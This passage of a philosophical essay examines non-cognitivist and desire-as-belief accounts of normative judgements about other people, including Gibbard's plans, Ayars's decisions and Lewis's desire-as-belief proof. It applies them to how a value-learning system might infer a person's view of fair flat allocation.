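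On this account, when the egoist judges that Tom should win, she prefers to make herself as happy as she can, and she believes that Tom can make himself as happy as he can only by winning. Her judgement about Harry combines the same preference with a similar belief about him. She has one preference and two compatible beliefs, and no wish about who wins the race. She also need not help Tom, because her preference concerns only her own happiness.

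Dreier can also distinguish the egoist from the egomaniac. If Alan is an egoist, he prefers to win, whereas if he is an egomaniac, he prefers to be such that Alan wins. The second property is odd because everybody has it if anybody does: when Alan wins, Josie is also such that Alan wins. So if Alan cannot win without Josie's help, the egomaniac will judge that she should help him, while the egoist will judge that she should do whatever is best for Josie.

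### The amnesiac and the shark

Ayars and Rosen object that Alan the egomaniac might forget who he is. He would still think that everyone should do what is best for him, whoever he is, but he would no longer have a special preference that Alan do well. His egomania therefore cannot be a preference about Alan. Josie could also prefer that Alan do well, but that would make her a devotee of Alan's, not an egomaniac.

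The natural repair is to say that an egomaniac prefers to be someone whom everyone serves. Alan can have this preference without knowing his own name. But Dreier's third step then gives the wrong result. Josie could also be someone whom everyone serves, if she made everyone serve her, so the step implies that Alan thinks she should make everyone serve her, when he actually thinks she should serve him.

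The shark raises a more general problem. On Dreier's account, the shark's preference to benefit himself already amounts to accepting that each person should benefit himself. That makes him an egoist, even if he has never thought about other people. Some philosophers would welcome this. R. M. Hare held that anyone who makes a moral judgement is logically committed to the same judgement about every relevantly similar case. Ayars and Rosen reply that a person can be committed to a judgement without having made it. The shark may be unreasonable not to generalise, but he can be cautious or simply uninterested, and Dreier's account doesn't allow for that. Their reply seems right, because people constantly settle what they themselves should do without forming a view about everyone else.

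Ayars and Rosen conclude that a non-cognitivist theory must assign a coherent state of mind to every coherent normative view, and different states to views that a person can hold separately. Medlin assumed that judging that someone should act is preferring that he do so. This theory fails the first requirement if egoism is coherent, and Dreier's theory fails the second. Ayars and Rosen consider two possible solutions.

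One option is to follow Gottlob Frege and suppose that each person thinks of himself through a concept that nobody else has. No one else could then share the shark's preference about himself, so it could not be the egoist's general view. But nobody has said which preference, on this approach, would make someone an egoist. It cannot be a preference that everyone benefit himself, because that is impossible in the race, and a selfish egoist would not want it anyway.

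The other option is to replace preferences with ordinary desires, which can conflict without being incoherent. Sasha may want to go to the cinema and also want to stay in with a book. Similarly, an egoist could want Tom to win and also want Harry to win. This passes both tests fairly well, but it brings back the view that Gregory's examples count against. Ayars and Rosen add the example of an economist who judges that rational people should benefit themselves but has no interest in whether they do. The proposal also makes too many judgements compatible. It should be incoherent to judge both that Tom should spend the whole afternoon at the track and that he should spend it at home, but under this proposal it is no worse than Sasha's conflicting desires.

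### Gibbard's plans for being someone else

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard argues that to conclude that one ought to leave is, roughly, to plan to leave. He applies this to Sherlock Holmes considering what his landlady, Mrs Hudson, ought to do. According to Gibbard, Holmes cannot decide for her, because she cannot act on his thinking in the way that he can later act on his own plans. But he can plan what to do in her plight, and this plan is his judgement about what she ought to do. Similarly, Jane's judgement that Jeff ought to buy the present is her plan to buy it if she is Jeff. Gregory treats such plans as conditional desires, because they motivate in much the same way.

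The theory fits Gregory's examples well. A conditional plan motivates Jane only if she believes its condition holds, and she does not believe that she is Jeff. The theory also solves Medlin's puzzle, because a person can consistently plan to win if she is Tom and to win if she is Harry.

*Deciding for Others* (Ayars, 2021) sets out Gibbard's idea of a complete plan, or hyperplan, which he uses to explain how such judgements fit together logically. A complete plan permits one or more actions in every situation that anyone could be in, where a situation includes which person one is. No real person has planned for everything, so Gibbard represents a person's actual planning by a set of complete plans. If Jane considers only the situation of being Jeff in the toyshop, where he can either buy the present or not, a complete plan can permit only buying, only not buying, or both.

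If Jane judges that Jeff ought to buy the present, her set contains only complete plans that permit only buying it. If she judges that it is not the case that he ought to, her set contains only complete plans that permit him not to buy it, whether or not they also permit him to buy it. No complete plan fits both descriptions, so Jane cannot consistently make both judgements. If she has no view, complete plans of all these kinds remain in her set. Gibbard can thus distinguish permitting something from not having considered it. This is his answer to the negation problem, the difficulty of saying what attitude the judgement "it is not the case that he ought to" could be.

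### Objections to Gibbard and his replies

Gregory distinguishes two versions of the view. In the simple version, Jane's judgement is a desire to buy the present if she, Jane, were in Jeff's circumstances. In the sophisticated version, which he thinks is Gibbard's own, her judgement is a desire to buy the present if she were Jeff and in Jeff's circumstances.

He objects that both versions have people planning for very strange situations. Jeff's circumstances must cover everything that bears on what he ought to do, including his ignorance, character and emotions. Jane will never be in those circumstances, and perhaps could not be. But judgements about other people are common, and children make them. Gregory points out that a boy who thinks girls are not supposed to have short hair did not reach this view by imagining that he was a girl. Ayars adds that people make judgements about the president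 of Venezuela and about characters in fantasy novels, and it is hard to see how planning to be such people would have benefited our ancestors.

Gibbard replies that thinking about other people's situations is a rehearsal for life. Some of the planning will turn out to be useful, and people may also have come to find it fascinating for its own sake. He also argues that a person may be unable to rule out a situation even though it is impossible. Ayars and Rosen illustrate this with Anastasia, who wakes up with amnesia and can sensibly plan for being Harry until she looks at her driving licence. Gregory doubts that this helps, because for someone with a working memory the possibility of being Harry is still extremely remote. Ayars does not think the objection is decisive, and it probably isn't, since a correct theory of a state of mind may surprise the people who are in that state.

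Gregory's other objection is that Gibbard treats two different judgements as the same. Jane can judge that Jeff ought to buy the present, and she can also judge that she ought to buy it if she were in Jeff's circumstances. On the simple version, both judgements are the same conditional desire, though Jane might make either without having thought about the other. People sometimes change a friend's mind about somebody else by asking "What if it were you?", which could not work if the two judgements were the same.

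A defender might answer that two people in exactly the same situation cannot differ in what they ought to do, so the two judgements must be both true or both false. Gregory replies that this is a claim about what people ought to do, and Jane may not accept it or may not have noticed what follows from it. The sophisticated version distinguishes the two judgements, but it apparently treats the judgement about Jeff as the same as Jane's judgement that she ought to buy the present if she were Jeff. Gregory admits that these are less obviously different.

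Ayars tries to show that judging what to do if one is a certain person is distinct from judging what that person should do. Suppose an egomaniac does not know whether she is Mary. She accepts that if she is Mary, she should do what is best for herself. She does not accept that Mary should do what is best for Mary, because if Mary is someone else, Mary should serve *her*. Ayars concedes that this test is not decisive either, since judgements can seem distinct and turn out to be the same. Her paper with Rosen uses the shark to make a similar point. If the shark bumps his head and forgets who he is, he will plan to look after Harry in case he is Harry, and likewise for Anastasia and everyone else he might be. On Gibbard's view, the bump has given him opinions about what Harry and Anastasia should do.

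Disagreement between two people is a more serious difficulty. Two friends are discussing Mary, whose marriage is unhappy. One says that Mary should leave, and the other says that it is not the case that she should. On Gibbard's view, the first friend's plan requires her to leave if she is Mary, and the second's permits her to stay if she is Mary. One person could not consistently have both plans. But each friend is planning only for herself, so neither plan forbids anything that the other permits. Similarly, two people don't disagree just because one plans to go to the beach and the other plans either to go or to stay at home.

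The sets of complete plans do not explain why two people with different plans disagree. They show that the two plans would conflict in one person, but that is also true of "I am happy" and "I am not", which two people can say without contradicting each other. Ayars mentions work on disagreement by Michael Ridge and Bob Beddor that a defender of Gibbard might be able to use. Without some such addition, non-cognitivists lose a promising way to explain moral disagreement, as a conflict of plans. The loss is large because they cannot explain it as a conflict of ordinary beliefs.

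Ayars also objects that Gibbard gets the subject of the judgement wrong. The friends are talking about Mary, not themselves. Gibbard relies on people's habit of giving advice by saying "If I were you, I wouldn't do that." Ayars thinks this shows only how people work out what to advise. Someone who wonders whether Zoe is nervous may ask whether they would be nervous in Zoe's place, but their belief that Zoe is nervous is still about Zoe alone.

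### Ayars's decisions for other people

Ayars proposes that judging that someone should do something, whether oneself or someone else, is always deciding that she do it. Gibbard thought that nobody could decide for another person in this way. Ayars answers with an example in which a diner asks a friend who knows the menu to decide what he will order. The friend thinks about his tastes and budget and says "You should get the burrito", or simply "Get the burrito." She has done more than give him information, because she has settled the question he asked her to settle. If all goes well, he will intend to order the burrito, just as he would if he had decided for himself.

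People rarely hand over their decisions so completely. More often they reason together about what one of them should do, and that person comes to agree. They also judge strangers and enemies who will never hear those judgements. Ayars argues that the all-things-considered "should" has the same meaning in all these settings, so it expresses the same state of mind. If the friend in the restaurant is expressing a decision, then someone who gossips about Mary is expressing one too.

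A decision in Ayars's sense comes after deliberation and just before intention. She compares it to the work of a passenger who reads the map and tells the driver to take the next exit, or that either turning would be fine, and leaves the driver to steer. Decision and intention are different, since a person can intend to do something without judging that she should. A shopper who takes one of several identical black dresses intends to take that one without judging that she should take it rather than the next. Someone who gets drunk knowing that she shouldn't has an intention that goes against her judgement.

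Ayars explains why Jane need not care what Jeff does by borrowing a distinction from A. S. Roth between the person who makes a decision and the person whose job it is to carry it out. The function of a decision is to lead the second person to form an intention. Jane's decision that Jeff buy a present is therefore supposed to motivate Jeff, and nothing has gone wrong if it doesn't motivate Jane. A desire that Jeff buy one, however, would be supposed to motivate Jane. So if desires are dispositions to act, Ayars has kept non-cognitivism by giving up conativism.

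Ayars responds to the objection that it is pointless to make decisions nobody will carry out. For example, a wife can judge that her unfaithful husband should stop cheating, although she knows he will not listen. Ayars replies that Gibbard already has to allow something similar, because people judge that they should not have had a third drink last night, when no plan can change what they did. She also compares these decisions to true beliefs that never guide anyone's actions but are not worse beliefs for that reason. The comparison is imperfect, because a useless belief can still succeed in being true, and it is less clear what a useless decision succeeds in.

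The proposal deals with the objections to Gibbard. The friends in the coffee shop have made decisions about Mary alone, and these conflict because one forbids her to stay and the other permits it. The egomaniac can plan to look after herself if she is Mary without deciding that Mary is to look after herself.

### The price of deciding for others

Decisions have to be jointly possible. Nobody can coherently decide to spend Saturday in Leeds and also decide to spend it in Lisbon. If judgements about other people are decisions too, the same rule applies across people. Suppose a friend tells a diner, "You should get the burrito", when the restaurant has only one left. If she then orders it herself, the diner will be puzzled. On Gibbard's view she would not be inconsistent, because her judgement was a plan only for what to do if she were the diner.

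The general rule is that if A should do one thing and B should do another, it must be possible for both to do so. Egoism breaks this rule in Medlin's race. Ayars therefore accepts Medlin's conclusion that egoism is incoherent, and regards this as a possible advantage because philosophers have long wanted such a refutation. She and Rosen also note that egoism seems odd even before one adopts a theory. If Tom and Harry both came for advice before the race, it would be strange to tell each that he should win.

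The egoist can instead say that everyone should *try* to do what is best for himself, since Tom and Harry can both try. Ayars also needs to appeal to trying. A burglar may think that the householder should call the police and that he himself should cut the telephone line. These judgments seem consistent, but the rule doesn't allow him to hold both. Ayars suggests he should say instead that the householder should try to call and that he himself should try to stop her.

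This is harder to accept in cases that have nothing to do with egoism. Ayars (2024), in *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons*, argues that if someone has a reason to do something, others have an equally strong reason not to prevent it. Suppose two parents are fighting over a bottle of medicine that each needs to save their own child. Ayars's view implies that neither parent has more reason to take the medicine than to let the other have it. She calls this a significant challenge, and answers that each parent has a further reason to try to get the medicine, because a parent who gave it up without a struggle would be treating her own child as no more important to her than anybody else's.

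That answer does not seem enough. A parent who asks what she ought to do wants to know whether to take the bottle, and the main reason to take it is that her child will otherwise die. Gregory's example of the two mothers raises the same problem. If only one of them can be saved, Ayars's account implies that the woman cannot coherently judge both that the stranger ought to save his mother and that she ought to save her own. Many people would find those judgements coherent.

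Ayars reports a doubt that Selim Berker raised about the argument concerning reasons. Suppose someone offers Ayars five dollars to stop Aisha from climbing Kilimanjaro. The money gives Ayars a reason, perhaps a weak one, to stop Aisha. But if reasons carried over between people as the argument assumes, the money would also give Aisha a reason not to climb, which is implausible. Ayars accepts that the principle may need some restriction but does not work one out.

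In *Why Plan-Expressivists Can’t Pick up the Moral Slack*, Margaret Shea attacks the rule about joint possibility itself. Shea defends a common form of reasoning: one person should do something but won't, so somebody else should. Ann's brother Bob has promised to visit their lonely great-aunt, whose nursing home allows only one visitor per weekend. Bob is selfish and has booked a luxury trip instead. It seems right to say that Bob should visit but that, since he won't, Ann should, even though they cannot both visit.

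Ayars replies that the two judgements answer different questions. Someone who asks what Ann should do assumes that Bob will be away, while someone who asks what Bob should do does not. Ayars calls this only an outline of a reply. One difficulty is that a speaker can make both judgements in the same sentence without appearing to withdraw the first when she makes the second. The judgement that Bob should visit is part of why Ann has to step in for him.

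In 2016, Núñez independently reached a conclusion like Ayars's, arguing that expressivists, who hold that moral sentences express non-cognitive attitudes, find it hard to explain both disagreement and agent-relative norms. At the time, Núñez thought disagreement mattered more, and that the best version of the theory would have to make many agent-relative views incoherent. The argument relied on the assumption that expressivists must treat normative judgements as desire-like. Núñez has since allowed that these judgements might instead be feelings or a unique kind of non-cognitive state.

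### What Maya's judgement would be

Gregory, Ayars and Rosen do not apply these accounts to value learning, so applying them to Maya is an inference. The inference holds only if her judgement about fairness is her view of what the system ought to do all things considered.

On Dreier's account, Maya prefers to have some property herself and believes that the system can have it only by ranking by date. The property might be treating people fairly whenever one has a list to draw up. Maya has no list to draw up, so this preference may never show in what she does about the flat. A learner would have to find out how she would want to behave if she had a list, and what she believes about the system. Alternatively, the property might be living in a world where applicants get fair treatment. Either everyone has that property or nobody does, so preferring to have it is the same as preferring that applicants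 get fair treatment, and a preference learner could look for it in the usual way.

The shark's problem would also affect a learner that relied on Dreier's account. Maya prefers to be first on the list. By Dreier's second step, the learner would conclude that she thinks every applicant should be first. If she also believed that Harry could be first only by bribing the agency, the learner would conclude that she thinks Harry should bribe it. She need not think either of these things.

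On Gibbard's account, Maya's judgement is a plan to rank by date if she is the system. It is hard to know what such a plan would involve. It is not much easier if her judgement is about the letting agency, because Maya cannot be an agency. In *Expressivism and Collectives*, Michael Ridge points out that Gibbard has to treat the judgement that the United States ought not to have invaded Iraq as a plan for what to do in the circumstances of the United States. Ridge argues that such judgements about collectives are a problem for expressivists generally.

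If the plan does make sense, a learner has to infer what Maya would do in the system's place, where she would have no application of her own. Her efforts to get the flat are poor evidence of that. Her rankings of applicants for flats she does not want would be more useful. Her sympathies would still influence those rankings, and the learner would have to allow for them.

On Ayars's account, Maya has decided, on the system's behalf, to rank by date, and this decision is supposed to motivate the system or the people who run it. If Maya does nothing to bring this about, that is not evidence that she lacks the judgement that the system ought to rank by date. The best evidence would be her answer if the system asked her what it ought to do, because the system would then be like the diner who asks his friend to choose. The learner would still have to tell whether she was answering that question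 or saying which list she would like.

Ayars's rule about joint possibility suggests a test of Maya's judgement, which is to ask her whether it would be all right to have a friend at the agency move her name up. If she judges that the system ought to rank by date, she cannot coherently also judge that she may do this. She can still coherently hope that the system puts her first, because hoping is not deciding, so asking which list she prefers is a worse test.

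## The view that desires are beliefs about reasons

Desire-as-belief, which Gregory defends, reverses conativism. It holds that every desire is a belief that one has a normative reason to do something, but that not every normative judgement is a desire. Dreier, Gibbard and Ayars each look for something like a desire that could be Jane's judgement about Jeff, and on this view the search is unnecessary.

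A normative reason is anything that counts in favour of an action. It need not be a moral reason, and other reasons may outweigh it. In his chapter for Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), Gregory holds that wanting to read Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*, for example, is the same state as believing that one has some reason to read it, perhaps that it will be fun. His later book, *Desire as Belief* (2021), compares desire with disbelief. To disbelieve that it will rain is just to believe that it won't, so disbelief is not a separate attitude from belief. Similarly, "desire" would be a name for beliefs about one's own reasons.

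Such a belief has both directions of fit, but towards different things. If Maya believes that she has reason to phone the agency, her belief ought to match the facts about her reasons, and her actions ought to match her belief. The view also explains why people can argue someone out of a desire. A person who hears good evidence that there is no reason to vote Conservative may stop wanting to. Someone offered a spare plane ticket to China will find out whether she wants to go by thinking about the sights, the food and the weather.

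On this view, Maya's desire to be first on the list is itself a normative belief, the belief that she has reason to get herself to the top. It does not contradict her belief that the system ought to rank by date, because the two beliefs are about different agents.

### The restricted motivation argument

The motivation argument fails for judgements like Jane's about Jeff, so Gregory restricts it to judgements a person could express by saying "I have reason to do this". Its conclusion is then only that these judgements are desires. He could have used a wider class, such as all simple judgements about what one ought to do oneself, but he chooses the narrow one mainly because it is easier to work with. The narrow class also leaves out logically complex judgements, such as Jane's judgement that it is not the case that she ought to drink tea. Gibbard needed his complete plans to say what attitude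 such a judgement could be, but on desire-as-belief it can be an ordinary belief that is not a desire.

The restricted argument does not establish desire-as-belief. Its conclusion is only that these judgements are desires, which a conativist can accept because the judgements might not also be beliefs. It does not follow, either, that all desires are judgements of this kind. Gregory therefore describes a *modest* version of the view as well, which divides desires into two kinds. A reflective desire is a belief that one has reason to do something, while a brute desire involves no normative belief. On the strict version, which Gregory prefers, there are no brute desires. Both versions have the same implications for Jane and Jeff, so one can argue that other-regarding judgements are not desires without choosing between the versions.

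The choice between the strict and modest versions would matter to someone trying to learn from Maya's behaviour. She might keep checking her place on the list at two in the morning. On the strict version, if a desire is moving her, she believes she has some reason to check. On the modest version, she may have a brute desire to check, and her behaviour may reveal nothing about what she thinks she has reason to do.

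In the journal *Mind*, a philosopher reviewing *Desire as Belief* questions the premise that only desires can motivate. In the reviewer's example, someone asks Kunal whether he wants to help at a soup kitchen. He says he is exhausted and doesn't much want to, but he thinks he has most reason to help, so he goes. His belief about his reasons seems to motivate him without much contribution from any desire.

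Gregory replies to cases like this that people who say they don't want to do something often mean that they dislike some part of it. Tabatha, whose teeth are in an awful state, insists that she doesn't want to go to the dentist, but she may phone the surgery and say "I want to see the dentist today." Gregory takes her to mean that she doesn't want the pain, although all things considered she wants to go. The reviewer answers that Kunal implies he does have a weak desire to help, and then says that something else is moving him. The reviewer suggests that "want" has two senses, a narrow one and a broad one that covers any state directed at a goal. If so, it is easy to accept that only desires motivate, if "desire" is meant broadly, but then the conclusion that Kunal's judgement is a desire is much less interesting. Gregory can still say that a theory with one sense of "want" is simpler, and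 the reviewer allows that this might settle the matter.

### How desires make actions reasonable

Gregory's argument for the strict version starts from the claim that desires can make actions reasonable as well as cause them. Suppose Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan does not, although both would enjoy one equally. Gregory thinks it is then reasonable for Vernon to get a milkshake in a way that it is not for Jordan. Beliefs about reasons have the same effect. If Linda believes she has a reason to visit her father, it is to that extent rational for her to visit him. Gregory explains the shared effect by arguing that desires are beliefs about reasons.

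A theory on which desires are only dispositions to act has trouble explaining how a desire can make an action sensible. In an example of Warren Quinn's, a man is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across, though he sees no reason to. The disposition explains why he turns the radios on, but it does not make doing so sensible. Gregory concludes that desires must represent their objects as favoured in some way.

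This argument also explains why Jane's judgement about Jeff is not a desire. Believing that Jeff has reason to buy a present does not make it reasonable for Jane to do anything, unless she also believes something about her own reasons. Without this explanation, a critic could complain that Gregory had simply defined desire to exclude judgements about other people.

A rival theory holds that desires are appearances of the good rather than beliefs. A straight stick in water looks bent even to someone who knows it is straight, and on this theory an action can similarly seem good to someone who believes it is not. Gregory objects that an appearance one knows to be false does not make it reasonable to act on it. He also argues that when appearances and beliefs conflict, desires follow the beliefs. The trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* made the film look thrilling, but he did not much want to see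 it because reviews and friends had told him it was terrible. *The King's Speech* looked excruciatingly dull, but he made sacrifices to see it because he had heard it was fantastic. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, defends the appearance theory and argues that Gregory overestimates how far desires respond to evidence. The film examples certainly favour Gregory's view, but people who have learned that a snack is bad for them often go on wanting it just as much.

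The reviewer also thinks that the argument ties rationality too closely to the strength of desires. On Gregory's view, the strength of a desire is how weighty its holder believes the reason to be. So if someone strongly wants a latte and only weakly wants to spend the same money on food for a homeless person, it is rational for her, other things being equal, to buy the latte. The reviewer would prefer to say that a desire makes an action intelligible. Gregory could answer that anyone with the stronger desire for the latte believes she has more reason to buy it, and that it is rational for her to act on that belief even if it is false. This answer assumes that no one can have a strong desire without believing there is a weighty reason to satisfy it, and most of the objections to his view are denials of this assumption.

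### Appetites, animals and wanting what is bad

Hunger, for example, seems to be a desire to eat that comes on without any thought about reasons. Gregory answers that the word "hunger" covers both a feeling in the abdomen and a desire for food. Either can occur without the other. People order dessert when they are full, and someone on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat. Although the feeling is not a belief, the desire may well be one, since people usually treat the feeling as a reason to eat.

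Weakness of will threatens this view less than it seems to. Sally knows she has very good reasons to give up smoking but keeps smoking. If asked, though, she would say she would rather stop. Gregory concludes that she wants to stop but cannot motivate herself, since a desire can have the power to motivate someone without actually doing so.

Amy, a heroin addict, is a harder case. She believes she has very little reason to take the drug but craves it strongly. Gregory suggests that a weak desire may be producing far more motivation than it should, that a compulsion which is not a desire may be driving her, or that both may be happening while she also wants to avoid withdrawal. Any of these is possible, but once Gregory allows that compulsions and drives can move people without being desires, the strict version begins to look like the modest one, because "drive" seems to be a new name for a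 brute desire.

Some people seem to want things because those things are bad. David Velleman's example is Satan, and Michael Stocker describes a man who feels so guilty that he wants to make his own life worse. These cases are awkward for the view that desiring something is believing it good. Gregory instead takes desires to be beliefs about reasons, so he can say that Satan believes he has reason to do evil and the guilty man believes he has reason to harm himself.

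Gregory answers the objection that desires are too wild to be beliefs by arguing that beliefs can be wild too, and in particular that they can persist after their holder has rejected them. In a passage from the book, which Gregory posted on a blog in 2021, a person who has given up a Wednesday yoga class after many years keeps finding herself believing that she has yoga on Wednesday. A passenger who judges that planes are perfectly safe still checks whether the wings look wobbly. Similarly, a woman might judge that she has no significant reason to meet her ex-boyfriend but keep thinking that she should, and that thought could be a desire that she consciously rejects.

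The reviewer doubts that this can explain every case. In one example, someone who has been working in the hot sun passes a vat of red, creamy paint that looks just like a strawberry smoothie, and he feels strongly drawn to drink it. He knows that it would taste awful and is convinced that he has no reason to drink it. If the attraction is a belief that he has a weighty reason to drink the paint, he flatly contradicts himself, and he does not seem that confused. Gregory might say that he is merely thirsty, but he is drawn to the look of the paint, not just to drinking something. The reviewer is inclined to call the attraction a desire that consists in an appearance. Gregory can deny that it is a desire. On the modest version it can be a brute desire, which seems a more natural description than either of Gregory's.

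Animals raise a similar problem, because cats seem to want milk but not to have beliefs about reasons. In his chapter, Gregory offers two answers. The first is that perhaps a cat can believe it has reason to do something with only a minimal grasp of what a reason is, just as it can want milk without knowing that milk comes from mammals. The second is that animals have drives but no desires, much as a car has no desires even when we say it "doesn't want to start". He thinks the first answer may be right for chimpanzees and the second for salmon.

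The later book gives a fuller account, on which a state is a belief about reasons because of the role it plays. It responds to beliefs about what is good and about what leads to what, and it produces motivation and further beliefs about reasons. Many animals have states that play only something like this role, so they have only something like desires. People who think humans share their basic desires with animals will find this hard to accept, but they can adopt the modest version and say that the cat's desire for milk is brute.

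### Lewis's proof

In *Desire as Belief* (1988), David Lewis defended the Humean theory of motivation against the view that a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she believes it would be good. He argued that this view, which is about how strong a desire is rather than what a desire is, is inconsistent with standard decision theory.

To state this precisely, let C be a person's credences, the degrees of confidence between 0 and 1 that she has in various propositions. C(G | A) is her credence in G on the supposition that A is true. Let V(A) be the desirability of A, which is the expected value of the world given A. If A could come true in several ways, A₁, A₂ and so on, then

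V(A) = V(A₁) × C(A₁ | A) + V(A₂) × C(A₂ | A) + …

Let G be the proposition that A is good. The thesis is that

V(A) = C(G)

where desirability is also on a scale from 0 to 1. Lewis's opponent thinks that this is a requirement of rationality, so the equation has to remain true when a rational person learns something new.

Suppose A is "Maya gets the flat" and G is "it is good that Maya gets the flat". Getting the flat is worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it is not. Maya has a credence of 0.5 that she will get the flat and 0.6 that getting it is good, and she regards the two questions as independent. V(A) is therefore 0.6, as the thesis requires.

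A reliable friend who knows the agency now tells her that she will get the flat unless it is good. This is equivalent to "A or G", which rules out the possibility that she misses a flat that is not good. She divides her other credences by 0.8 so that they add up to 1 again.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| She gets it, and that is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| She gets it, and that is not good | 0.2 | 0.25 |
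| She misses it, and getting it is good | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| She misses it, and getting it is not good | 0.2 | 0 |

Her credence that getting the flat is good rises to 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75. But V(A) depends only on the two possibilities in which she gets it. The friend has not ruled out either, and their ratio is the same as before, so V(A) is still 0.6 (0.375/0.625). The thesis implies that V(A) equals her credence that getting the flat is good, so it is false.

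The result is intuitive. The friend has given Maya some evidence that the flat is good, but only because it might be the kind of flat someone else gets. If she supposes she gets it, she has no more reason than before to expect it to be good.

The example is close to the simpler proof that Lewis published in 1996, which Hájek and Pettit set out in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004). If the thesis survives all learning, it must hold after the person learns A. Learning A should not change V(A), which already supposes that A is true, but it changes her credence in G to C(G | A). So V(A) must equal C(G | A). But V(A) also equals C(G), so C(G) = C(G | A). The thesis therefore requires a rational person always to treat whether A is true as irrelevant to whether A is good, yet a single remark from a friend is enough to connect the two. Hájek and Pettit add that the gap can be large, so it would not help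 to say that desire and credence are only nearly equal, or proportional.

Lewis's original 1988 proof covers evidence that changes credences without making anything certain. Except in trivial cases, such a change affects C(G) and V(A) by different formulas, so they are no longer equal.

### Which versions escape

In a 1989 reply to Lewis, Huw Price proposed one way to avoid this problem, which is to tie desire to the conditional credence, so that V(A) = C(G | A). The equation holds in the example, because both sides are 0.6 before and after the friend speaks. It is also a natural view for someone who thinks that desires depend on beliefs about the good. When Maya considers how much she wants the flat, she is presumably asking how good it would be if she got it.

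Lewis's equation also ignores how good things are. Maya may be certain that a dull flat would be slightly good for her, and only 60 per cent confident that a second flat would be good, but expect the second to be wonderful if it is good. She could reasonably want the second flat more. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that a rational person's desire for something equals its expected goodness. To calculate this, she multiplies each degree of goodness the thing might have by her credence that it has that degree, and adds the results. If she uses credences conditional on A, and the only degrees are 1 and 0, the result is again C(G | A).

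Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this principle, which is consistent with decision theory, and that neither needs the one that Lewis refuted. This makes it less useful to the opponents, since a principle that Humeans can accept does not show that desires are beliefs. Lewis regarded a principle of this sort as anti-Humean, but not in the way that mattered. The principle may also face a technical difficulty, because *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (2015) presents a proof that it and three other reasonable conditions can all hold only in trivial cases. A defender of the principle must therefore reject at least one of the other three conditions.

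Lewis assumed that for each A there is one fixed proposition G, whatever anyone believes or wants. Hájek and Pettit keep his equation but propose that which proposition "A is good" expresses may depend partly on the person's state of mind. After the friend speaks, "getting the flat is good" would express a different proposition, and Maya's credence in it could be 0.6. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. One can always find some proposition with the right credence, but nothing makes it the proposition that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories in ethics already treat goodness or rightness as relative to an agent's state of mind. This gives anyone who holds such a theory an independent explanation of the change in G, but it doesn't help someone who thinks that goodness is the same for everyone.

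Byrne and Hájek (1997) strengthen Lewis's 1996 result in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* and then look for ways around it. Lewis's opponent could adopt a version of causal decision theory, which assesses an act by what it would cause rather than what it is evidence for, though other philosophers doubt that this helps. The opponent could also say that the proof applies only to highly idealised agents, or deny that decision theory can express the view at all. The last reply has some force, since the idea that beliefs about the good can motivate is much older than decision theory and does not obviously imply an equation. But anyone who relies on it needs another account of the strength of desires.

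Another group of replies concerns what happens to a desire when its object becomes certain. Lewis's 1996 proof assumes that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, argue that the thesis is consistent with this assumption if one distinguishes propositions about what is good from propositions about ordinary facts. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, call the assumption Invariance and show that it conflicts with the standard formulation of the decision theory that Lewis was using. But dropping Invariance does not save the simple thesis, because they also refute, without assuming it, every version that allows only two levels of goodness, including the one in the example of Maya's flat.

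Most critics have accepted that Lewis's proof is sound and have argued about how much it shows. An exception is Campbell's *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (2017), which claims that principles Lewis himself accepted disprove one of his assumptions. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and John Hawthorne's *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems* (2016) argues that results like Lewis's can be proved from weaker assumptions than he used, and that similar arguments apply to claims about what might be so and about which of two things is better. A non-cognitivist might reply that claims about value have no truth conditions. Russell and Hawthorne argue that this reply can work only if its defenders also give up basic principles about how people revise their opinions.

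### What the proof means for Gregory and for AI systems

Gregory sets Lewis's proof aside in his 2017 chapter. The proof does not apply directly to his view, which concerns a person's reasons for her own acts, not the goodness of whatever she might want to be true. He also measures the strength of a desire by how weighty the person believes her reason is, not by how confident she is that she has one. On his view, someone certain that she has a slight reason to tidy her desk has a slight desire to tidy it. By Lewis's equation, someone certain that tidying it is good has the strongest possible desire to do so.

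The proof could still cause trouble for a more detailed version of the view. Suppose Maya is unsure how much reason she has to phone the agency. An obvious suggestion is that the strength of her desire is the expected weight of the reason. If she calculates this from her present credences, and strengths of desire also follow the rule for V, we can construct an example like the one about the flat. Evidence that she will phone unless she has a strong reason to phone would raise the expected weight and leave V unchanged. Gregory could avoid this by using credences conditional on her phoning, which works for Broome. He could also deny that strengths of desire follow the rule for V. The reviewer of his book notes that the numbers in decision theory may not represent desires in the ordinary sense.

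Lewis's thesis covered any proposition, including the proposition that the system ranks by date. If it were true, a value learner could measure how strongly a rational Maya wants the system to rank by date and infer her credence that this would be good. The proof shows that the two numbers can differ even in a rational person. Gregory's view does not support this inference either, because it does not imply that Maya wants the system to do what she thinks it ought to do.

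Lewis's proof still allows an AI system to act on its credences about what is good. An assistant that is uncertain which flat would be better for Maya can work out the expected goodness of each, given that she gets it, and choose the flat with the higher value. This is Broome's principle, and Lewis's proof does not apply to it. Designers cannot, however, build a system that follows the decision theory Lewis used, learns from evidence in the usual way, and always values an outcome at exactly its credence in one fixed proposition, that the outcome is good.

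## What comparisons between options cannot record about a judgement

Suppose Maya's brother thinks that the system may rank applicants by date but does not have to, because a lottery would be just as fair. He has a definite view about what the system ought to do, but the view does not seem to consist in wanting any particular list. Gregory uses judgements of this kind in a further argument against conativism, which applies even to judgements about oneself. He compares four states that Jane might be in with the desires available to match them:

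| Judgement | Desire |
|---|---|
| Jane judges that she ought to drink tea | She wants to drink tea |
| Jane judges that she ought not to drink tea | She wants not to drink tea |
| Jane judges that it is not the case that she ought to drink tea | ? |
| Jane does not judge that she ought to drink tea | She has no desire to drink tea |

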